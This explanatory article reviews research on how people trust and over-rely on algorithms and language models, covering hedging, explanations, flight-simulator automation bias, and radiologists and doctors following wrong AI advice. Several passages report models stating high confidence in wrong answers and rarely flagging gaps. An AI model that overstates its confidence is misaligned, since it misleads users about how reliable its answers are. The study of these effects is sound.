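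Other experiments found the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. It is unclear why the results differ, especially as Bigman worked on both projects.

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* that participants saw more bias in an algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the ratings labelled as the algorithm's were really theirs. A cash bonus for matching another participant's judgment of the bias did not change this, according to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants were also more likely to correct ratings they attributed to an algorithm.

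Celiktutan and colleagues report that participants thought race influenced algorithms more than it influenced them, but did not think the same of relevant information such as user reviews. Participants also saw bias as readily in other people's decisions as in those of algorithms trained on the participants' own decisions. This suggests that they were lenient toward themselves, not simply harsher on machines, which is compatible with their judging an algorithm more leniently than a stranger. An employer could use this by showing managers their own past decisions as the output of a model.

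### When a machine loses credit

Lee's experiment shows that trust in a machine's impartiality depends on the task. Each of 228 people read about one decision, made by either a manager or an algorithm acting without human intervention. They then rated the decision's fairness and their trust from 1 to 7. Lee chose two tasks that seemed to need mechanical skills (the first two in the table) and two that seemed to need human skills.

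| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory maintenance | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Scheduling café shifts | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Screening job applicants | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Evaluating call-centre staff | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Lee found no significant difference on the mechanical tasks, but could have missed a small one, with fewer than 30 people per group on average. Lee had expected people to find the algorithm fairer on the human tasks, where a manager's prejudices can have more influence, but they found it much less fair. They doubted that it could judge tone of voice or recognise a good applicant whose CV lacked the right keywords. They credited managers with the skill and authority to decide, and few worried that a manager might be biased. This dependence on the task may partly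 explain why the effect of names varied between scenarios in the study by Langer and colleagues.

Lee's participants preferred a human to screen applicants, while those in the experiments by Bigman and colleagues thought an algorithm more objective at the same job. The two results are compatible, because people can think a machine is wrong for a job and still believe that it has no prejudices. In another experiment by Bigman and colleagues, before participants had heard of any discrimination, they thought it less acceptable for an algorithm than for an HR specialist to screen CVs (57 against 73 out of 100), and were angrier with the company for using one. When they learned of discrimination, their anger rose by 41 points if an algorithm was responsible and by 49 if a specialist was, which left them about equally angry with both companies.

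People therefore give a machine more credit when they mainly fear favouritism or prejudice, and less when they fear the decision will miss something about the individual. Some also find it degrading to be assessed by a machine. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) used that complaint in the title of their study of whether people see such decisions as just, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*.

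Unlike the old picture of a rule-following machine, a language model can discuss a person's circumstances and can give different answers to the same question. It may therefore seem less rigid than a scoring program, but it has less claim to consistency. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, tested whether people still see AI as more objective and accurate by showing 233 participants a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, from a journalist or an AI news bot. The source made no significant difference overall to how objective or accurate the claim seemed. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic gave higher ratings on both measures. In a comparison the researchers had not planned, the source made a difference only among these people.

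The label "AI" may be losing its effect as people get used to AI-written text, although an experiment of this size could miss a small difference. A tweet also leaves a model little space to sound authoritative. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that chatbots seem neutral largely because they use an encyclopedic tone and often refer to "studies" or "research", which can make a disputed claim look settled.

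## How a language model's way of answering conveys authority

A language model, an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language, can give reasons for its answer, unlike a warning light or a numerical risk score. It usually does so in fluent prose, whether the answer is right or wrong. The answers themselves therefore convey authority, separately from the name that a vendor or employer chooses for the system.

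People judge a colleague's advice partly by its delivery. A junior doctor who is guessing may pause, look uncomfortable or offer to ask someone else. A model's text has no pauses or facial expressions, so readers depend on its wording. "I'm not sure" helps them only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

### Confidence and hedging

Small changes in a language model's wording can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The rate for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence, was 68%, the same as for "I'm fairly sure it's", so readers apparently take a plain answer as a fairly confident one.

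Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One group saw half of the AI's answers open with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time and got 72.8% of the questions right. People who saw no hedges agreed with it 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% right. People without the AI did about as well as the first group, at 74.2%. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

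Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The group that saw "I'm not sure" did almost as well on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, without directing them to particular errors.

Random hedging helps when a system is wrong half the time, but most systems that people choose to use are right more often than that. In this group, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. If these rough estimates held for other systems, random hedging would stop helping once a system was right more than about 74% of the time. Above that level, hedges would have to fall mainly on wrong answers to improve accuracy.

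The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers, which users don't normally see, often give some indication of which of its answers are weak. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78% and the people's estimates scored 59% to 60%, so most of the information in the probabilities about which answers were right had not reached the people.

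In a second experiment, the models' answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that reports its confidence accurately by keeping only the ratings for which this wording matched the model's internal confidence. People then judged the answers' reliability better, but their own final answers did not improve. They had no specialist knowledge, and when they changed a model's answer across the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants in the medical experiment could search the web, which may be why hedging helped them.

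### Explanations, length and sources

Readers also take length as a sign of quality. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation that came with a model's answer. The shortest explanations were about nine words and stated only the answer and the model's confidence. The longest were of typical length, 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

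In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people factual questions, along with answers from an invented model called Theta, and recorded how often the participants' final answers matched Theta's.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
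|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible. Explanations made people agree more with Theta in both cases. They also made people less curious. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71% of participants would have asked a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, but only 28% if it gave one.

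People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when the answers came with sources. This is encouraging, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, participants who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who click may be more careful anyway. The links were also real and mostly relevant. Some participants trusted answers more just because they had links, so fake citations could also raise trust.

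An explanation can also expose a mistake. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One was about whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and a participant noticed that its own population figures put the share closer to half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. With only three self-contradictory explanations, part of the difference could come from the questions.

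Explanations may not always make people more confident in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' average confidence was 5.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale whether they saw one of two types of explanation or none, and their self-reported reliance barely differed. They were more confident when the system's certainty was high. These results do not show how often participants followed wrong advice.

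### Conversation and apparent expertise

Advice may be more persuasive when people can ask questions about it. Rebholz, Koop and Hütter (2024) gave people numerical estimation tasks with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and others could ask for one. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* reports that the explanations and the chance to interact each increased the weight people gave the advice. Participants gave it more weight than their own first estimates, whereas people in older advice studies often favoured their own judgment. But they gave it less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor.

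Every participant in this study saw the same ChatGPT answers, which had been written in advance. The experiment did not test what happens when a user can object and the model can reply, as in an ordinary conversation. A user who doubts an answer might then get a second argument from the model instead of consulting another source.

Fluent text can also read like a professional's writing. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that people considered AI answers to health questions as valid as doctors' answers, despite the AI answers' low accuracy. In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. In another, they rated how valid, trustworthy and complete the answers were, and considered whether they would need to look for more information. A patient can judge whether an answer reads like a doctor's, but often cannot tell whether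 it is medically correct. Moral advice is even harder to check, because no test result will later show that it was wrong.

### How the format of advice affected radiologists

Specialists are better able to check a model's answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

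| Format of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed right diagnosis | Radiologists followed wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning diagnosed 12.2 percentage points more cases correctly than those who worked alone. The other two groups did not do significantly better than the unaided radiologists.

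The list's poor result is surprising, because doctors list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. They cite research on fault trees, branching diagrams of the possible causes of a problem, which suggests that people are less likely to notice omissions when a diagram names more options. A step-by-step answer gives one diagnosis and the claims that lead to it, such as what a feature of the scan means. A radiologist can check each claim against the scan and, if one is wrong, is free to consider any other diagnosis. Length does not explain the difference, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189.

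This explanation fits the comparison with the list better than the comparison with a single diagnosis. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who had seen almost no reasoning. They did better mainly because they accepted more of the right diagnoses and because GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that Theta's explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5.

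GPT-4's errors also differed across the three groups of radiologists. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases in the list format and four in the step-by-step format, and the extra errors may have been more tempting. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the list group scored 96% and the step-by-step group 94%. That restriction removes the cases where format could matter most, though, and step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But when they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, its lead over the list shrank from 9.7 points to 3.9 and was no longer significant. The experiment is good evidence that format can change how doctors use advice, but it is weaker evidence that hospitals should prefer a particular format.

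### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) includes "expressing uncertainty" and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions among the ways to limit the effects of a model's errors. An update in August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

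In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers its general-purpose Claude models, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to meet "high standards of honesty" and thinks some human-like qualities may be desirable in it. A human-like manner would help users judge an answer if it included the hesitation a colleague shows when guessing, but fluency without that hesitation could make a guess harder to recognise.

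OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that an AI grader judged 72% of GPT-4o's responses compliant, 89% of GPT-5 Thinking's and 87% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's. The 596 test prompts range from tone to dangerous requests, so these scores are a poor measure of how the models handle uncertainty.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models gave 75% of their wrong answers without a hedge. They hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (25% versus 11%), but 40% of unhedged answers were still wrong. The models were especially poor at pointing out that a question was incomplete. In 471 answers to prompts that did not make clear who or what they were about, the models stated their assumption or mentioned the gap only 27 times.

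Asking a model to rate its confidence does not reliably reveal when it is wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories and found that 120 of 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, gave an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time, so it made roughly nine times as many errors as its stated confidence implied. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its actual accuracy in the easier of two conditions, and the model was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The difference between the two models suggests that overconfidence is avoidable.

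Even an overconfident model can be useful if its confidence is higher for the answers it gets right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It greatly overestimated its chances, but tended to give higher estimates for the conjectures it settled. A mathematician could therefore use the ratings to decide which of its attempts to read first, but not to judge whether a proof is correct.

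### The case against more hedging

A developer could easily make a model hedge more often, but people might then reject more correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system hedged some of its answers, and 69% of the hedged answers were wrong. For these wrong answers, acceptance was 41% with hedging and 57% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the correct answers that the system hedged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

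These figures imply that for every 100 hedges, people would accept about 11 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64% of hedged answers were wrong. If people reacted to those hedges in the same way, they would accept about 10 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones. Placing hedges better prevents most of the drop in acceptance of right answers. When the researchers hedged only wrong answers, acceptance of right ones fell from 79% to 74%, which could have been chance.

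A user who doubts a right answer often only has to spend time checking it, but counting answers in this way assumes that the answer is lost. In the medical experiment of 2024, people reported using their own web searches for 34% of the answers that opened with "I'm not sure" and 23% of the unhedged answers in the same group. A few minutes' search is worthwhile if it could prevent a wrong dose, but those minutes add up for a user who asks a hundred routine questions a day.

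Developers also have a commercial reason to limit hedging. People who saw "I'm not sure" in that experiment were less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges). *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Cutting caveats and overstatement is a sensible aim, but whether users benefit depends on which caveats are removed.

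Most participants in one medical experiment thought the system hedged because it could not answer the question well, but a few suspected that it did so "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". That suspicion is fair when a disclaimer appears under every answer, because it gives users no reason to check one answer more carefully than another.

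## How people stop checking: the laboratory evidence

People can make errors by relying on a machine even when they know it makes mistakes and have a reliable way to check it. Psychologists showed this in the 1990s with simple flight simulators, which let them control when an aid failed and what else the participant could see at that moment. The aids displayed short messages that were not presented persuasively, and the researchers warned participants that the aids could be wrong.

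### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

In the first experiment in Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes each on a desktop computer. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or one of four gauges went red, and a different button if three gauges went red together. The map and gauges produced 100 such events. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who wasn't watching could miss the event.

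Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. These students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right. The other half had only the map and gauges.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Of the 39 aided students whose results the report gives, nine followed all six and one followed none. The aided group still did better overall, because the aid helped with the other 88 events.

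| Type of event | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with wrong instructions | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The unaided students' score on the events with wrong instructions can be calculated from their total score. For the unannounced events, any button press counted, even a wrong one, because it showed that the student had noticed something. This may partly explain why unaided students scored 97% on the unannounced events and 82% on the 88 ordinary ones.

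Each correct announcement raised the average score by about an eighth of an event, and each failure lowered it by about half an event. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping if it had failed on one event in five, though students might have watched a less reliable aid more closely.

Published summaries of the experiment emphasised the errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) state in the abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that participants without an aid outperformed those with one on a monitoring task. That is true of the twelve events where the aid failed, but not of all 100. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that participants with the aid missed 41% of unannounced events and followed 65% of wrong instructions, while those without it missed 3% of the same events, but it omitted the aided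 group's higher overall score.

### Trust and responsibility

After the last trial, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, which suggests that overrating it was not why they followed it. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but their average estimates were 81% and 82%. Some of them may have trusted it more at the start, however, and lowered their opinion as they caught its mistakes.

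Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the map and gauges made more errors, with correlations of .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors. The second correlation is high for a two-question scale, and implies that differences in agreement could account for about 44% of the variation in commission errors. Students again answered the questionnaire at the end, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

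The report's text and table disagree about how perceived reliability relates to errors. According to the text, students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and the overall picture is "somewhat contradictory". In the table, students made fewer errors the more often they thought the aid had failed. Their estimates of missed events correlated at −.32 with omission errors and −.28 with commission errors. For their estimates of wrong instructions, the correlations were −.35 and −.44, and only these two are statistically significant.

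A student who estimates more failures thinks the aid is less reliable, so the table links lower trust to fewer errors. This is not contradictory, and the text's account probably comes from misreading the minus signs. Cause and effect could run in either direction, since a student who kept checking the gauges would have made fewer errors and also noticed more of the aid's failures. If the table is right, differences in trust may help explain which students made errors, even though the group as a whole did not overrate the aid.

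In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka said that people like to take shortcuts. The magazine also listed three social explanations: people make less effort in a group, even when the other member is a computer; they feel less responsible for a shared task; and they obey authority, which a computer may seem to have. The correlations best fit the second explanation. The experiment could not test obedience to authority, because every aided student heard the same modest description of the aid. Testing that would require giving some students a grander description and counting their errors.

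### Three routes to a commission error

A person who follows a wrong instruction from a machine may have failed to look at the evidence against it, looked without taking it in, or understood it and trusted the machine over it. Skitka's simulator recorded which buttons the students pressed but not what they looked at, so the data could not show which of these had happened.

Skitka tested whether people discount other evidence by describing the conflict to them in writing. In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students first answered questions to show they understood this. They then made 18 choices between the engines, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges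 (50%, 80% or 90% for each) and in whether an airport was close by or far away. Some passages of the report give the highest reliability level as 99%.

On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average score was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it, and when the two were equally reliable, neither had a significant advantage. Similar scenarios gave averages of −0.01 for a car (69 students) and 0.04 for a nuclear power station (61 students).

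These two scenarios did reveal a different bias, a preference for action. In each, one source recommended doing something (stopping the car or shutting down the reactor) and the other recommended carrying on. In the nuclear scenario, students preferred to shut down whichever source recommended it. The averages imply that they did so in 68% of cases when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges did. In the car scenario, they preferred stopping in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one.

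This preference could have inflated the commission errors in the simulator, where the aid always prompted students to press something and the gauges often showed that no response was needed. It cannot explain the omission errors, in which students did nothing.

Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges. But students given the written scenarios had to read both sources and show that they had understood them, so the scenarios could test only one of the three routes, discounting. The results are evidence against discounting, but they don't show whether people in the simulator failed to look or looked without taking in what they saw.

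They are also weaker evidence against discounting than they seem, because people do not always act as they say they would. According to Aviation Today, almost all the airline pilots in a more realistic simulator shut down an engine after a false fire message, but in a questionnaire afterwards they answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Tracking what people looked at

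In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an aid offered a diagnosis, and students could check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could tell from the log of clicks whether a student's check was complete. The students had spent a whole session learning the system and had passed a test on it, and the researchers had told them to check the aid's diagnoses.

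In the first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students who had an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 who worked without one identified the same fault correctly. A preference for action cannot explain this, because the fault was real and needed repair either way.

Seven of the 18 had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. The students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading that did not fit the diagnosis, whereas those who missed it moved on at their normal pace. The two groups had spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was right.

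The 11 could have noticed the conflict and quickly decided to trust the aid, so Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly.
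- One had opened them all, reported them correctly and accepted the diagnosis anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall every necessary reading. Three of the four students who looked at the evidence without taking it in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It was much too low, but the aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow. They may have glanced at the reading and filled in the value they expected, or read it properly and later remembered it to match their decision. The timings in the first experiment favour the first explanation, since someone who notices a conflict would normally pause over it.

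Discounting was therefore rare in this task, which agrees with the written scenarios. But nearly half of the errors in the second experiment, and more than half in the first, came from people who had clicked on everything they needed to check. A log of the files a reviewer opened would not have distinguished them from the people who caught the mistake. These proportions are uncertain because they come from 29 errors in all. Error rates also vary widely between similar experiments. In one earlier study with this kind of task, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in another, 75% did.

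The first experiment also compared aids that did different amounts of the work. One only diagnosed the fault, another also listed what to do, and a third carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its plan. Students with the third aid ordered the correct repair after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two. They more often skipped the tests when a diagnosis was hard to confirm and they had to test the system as well as read it. But they did not accept the wrong diagnosis more often. Five of 14 accepted it, compared with six who had only a diagnosis and seven who also had a list of actions. Groups of 14 are too small to show whether an aid that does more of the work also leads to more commission errors.

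### The attention model and workload

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains complacency and most automation bias as effects of attention. In its model, the person's attitudes, the situation and the system's properties determine how much attention the person gives to the information behind the machine's output. Paying less attention usually does no harm, because the machine is usually right. It also saves effort, so the person checks a little less the next time. If the machine fails and the person notices, they trust it less and pay more attention again.

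In the model, omission and commission errors come from the same process. A person who has stopped attending to the gauges will miss both events that the aid fails to announce and evidence that an announcement is wrong. This explanation fits the results from the life-support task better than the idea that people weigh the evidence but give the machine too much weight.

According to the model, complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. People often missed the malfunctions the system had failed to detect. When monitoring was their only task, they detected these malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This result does not necessarily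 contradict Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch an uneventful display for long, because each session lasted only 30 minutes, about the limit she gave.

Some kinds of extra load do not have this effect. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors, participants made both omission and commission errors, but harder tasks and interruptions did not make these errors more common. This may be because people can reread a prescription after an interruption, whereas they have to operate a joystick and watch the gauges at the same time.

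It is also unclear what people do with the attention they save. The aided students in Skitka's simulator were no better with the joystick than the unaided ones, and found the work just as hard. In the life-support task, students whose aid automated the most became better at remembering to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. The model would predict the improvement in the life-support task, but the simulator result suggests that people can stop checking without doing anything else better.

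### Steady reliability and the first failure

How closely people watch an automated aid can depend on both how reliable it is and how steady that reliability is. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the automated system detected either a constant share of malfunctions or a share that alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant system were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one. One constant system had high reliability and another had low reliability, so people can become complacent even when a system is not highly reliable.

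Under the attention model, this may be because people using a steady system soon learn what to expect, settle on a level of checking and have little reason to change it. If the system is also highly accurate, nearly every check confirms its output. An alternating system's failures are hard to overlook during its bad periods, and the caution they produce can last into the next good period.

The second life-support experiment supports this last step. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the beginning. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis later, two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had never seen it fail. The early failure also lowered students' trust, and their ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Those ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that the effect of the failure had worn off, because the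 students' checking hardly declined. Over the session they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no early failure.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow a wrong one. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. This does not fit well with a model in which each success further reduces checking. Perhaps most of the decline happens early, as the 20 minutes in the flight simulation suggest, or perhaps groups of 22 are too small to show a gradual change. Manzey and colleagues warn that such effects develop over months or years in real work, so a session of a few hours cannot show how long people remain cautious after a failure.

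People may miss a larger share of a more reliable aid's failures and still make fewer errors in total. Suppose one aid fails on 10 events in 100, in noticeable bad patches, and its user catches 80% of the failures. Another aid fails at a steady rate of one event in 100, and its user catches only 30%. The first user lets through two errors per 100 events and the second lets through 0.7, even though each failure of the second aid is three and a half times as likely to go uncaught.

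## How often professionals and users of current AI follow wrong advice

The simulator experiments mostly tested students on tasks they had just learned. Experienced radiologists, army cadets and people using ChatGPT also follow wrong advice, at published rates ranging from about 4% to 80%. Studies differ in how often the advice is wrong, how easily people can check it and what counts as following it, so a high rate does not always mean people were careless.

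### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

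| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged most of the mammograms.

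The gaps between the columns overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the scores in the first column include help from correct ones. The experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, since women in either category 1 or 2 return to routine screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

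A smaller experiment used a real AI system and subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with the system's advice, but the researchers had secretly moved 30% of its ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Human-AI Coevolution, a website that summarises such research, reports automation bias in 36% of the altered cases when the AI gave no explanation. The least experienced radiologists were again the most susceptible.

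Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how often people overlook a cancer because the AI did not mark it, which neither of the two results above shows. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with software from the company Lunit. The researchers chose cases that the software would often get wrong. It missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms in 14 healthy cases.

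Working alone, the readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the software missed, compared with 39% when they used the software. Eye-tracking showed that they fixated slightly less often on these images when using it, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may therefore have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless, much as students in the life-support experiment opened the right readings without taking them in.

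False alarms did no comparable harm. Among the healthy cases that the software flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% when working alone and 39% with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the software, even though it displayed three false prompts. Readers may have dismissed the prompts and treated the rest of the image as safe, which would have made them overlook both real cancers and harmless spots. But every reader worked alone first, so they may instead have become less willing to recall women the second time.

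These results describe what happens when the software misses a cancer, which it did far more often in this set of cases than it would in ordinary screening. They do not rule out an overall benefit from using AI. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites a study, published a week later in the same journal, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

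### Doctors using ChatGPT and other aids

Doctors can ignore a chatbot more easily than a mark on a scan, because they have to choose to consult it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

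Doctors given ChatGPT advice without planted errors scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the rest. The training did not prevent this loss, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether training reduced it. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether doctors did worse with the flawed advice than they would have alone.

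Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year medical students to rank possible diagnoses for one case, then to rank them again with a chatbot's help. Average accuracy rose, with 65 students improving and 26 getting worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they seemed to notice that it had changed their minds without knowing whether the change was for the better.

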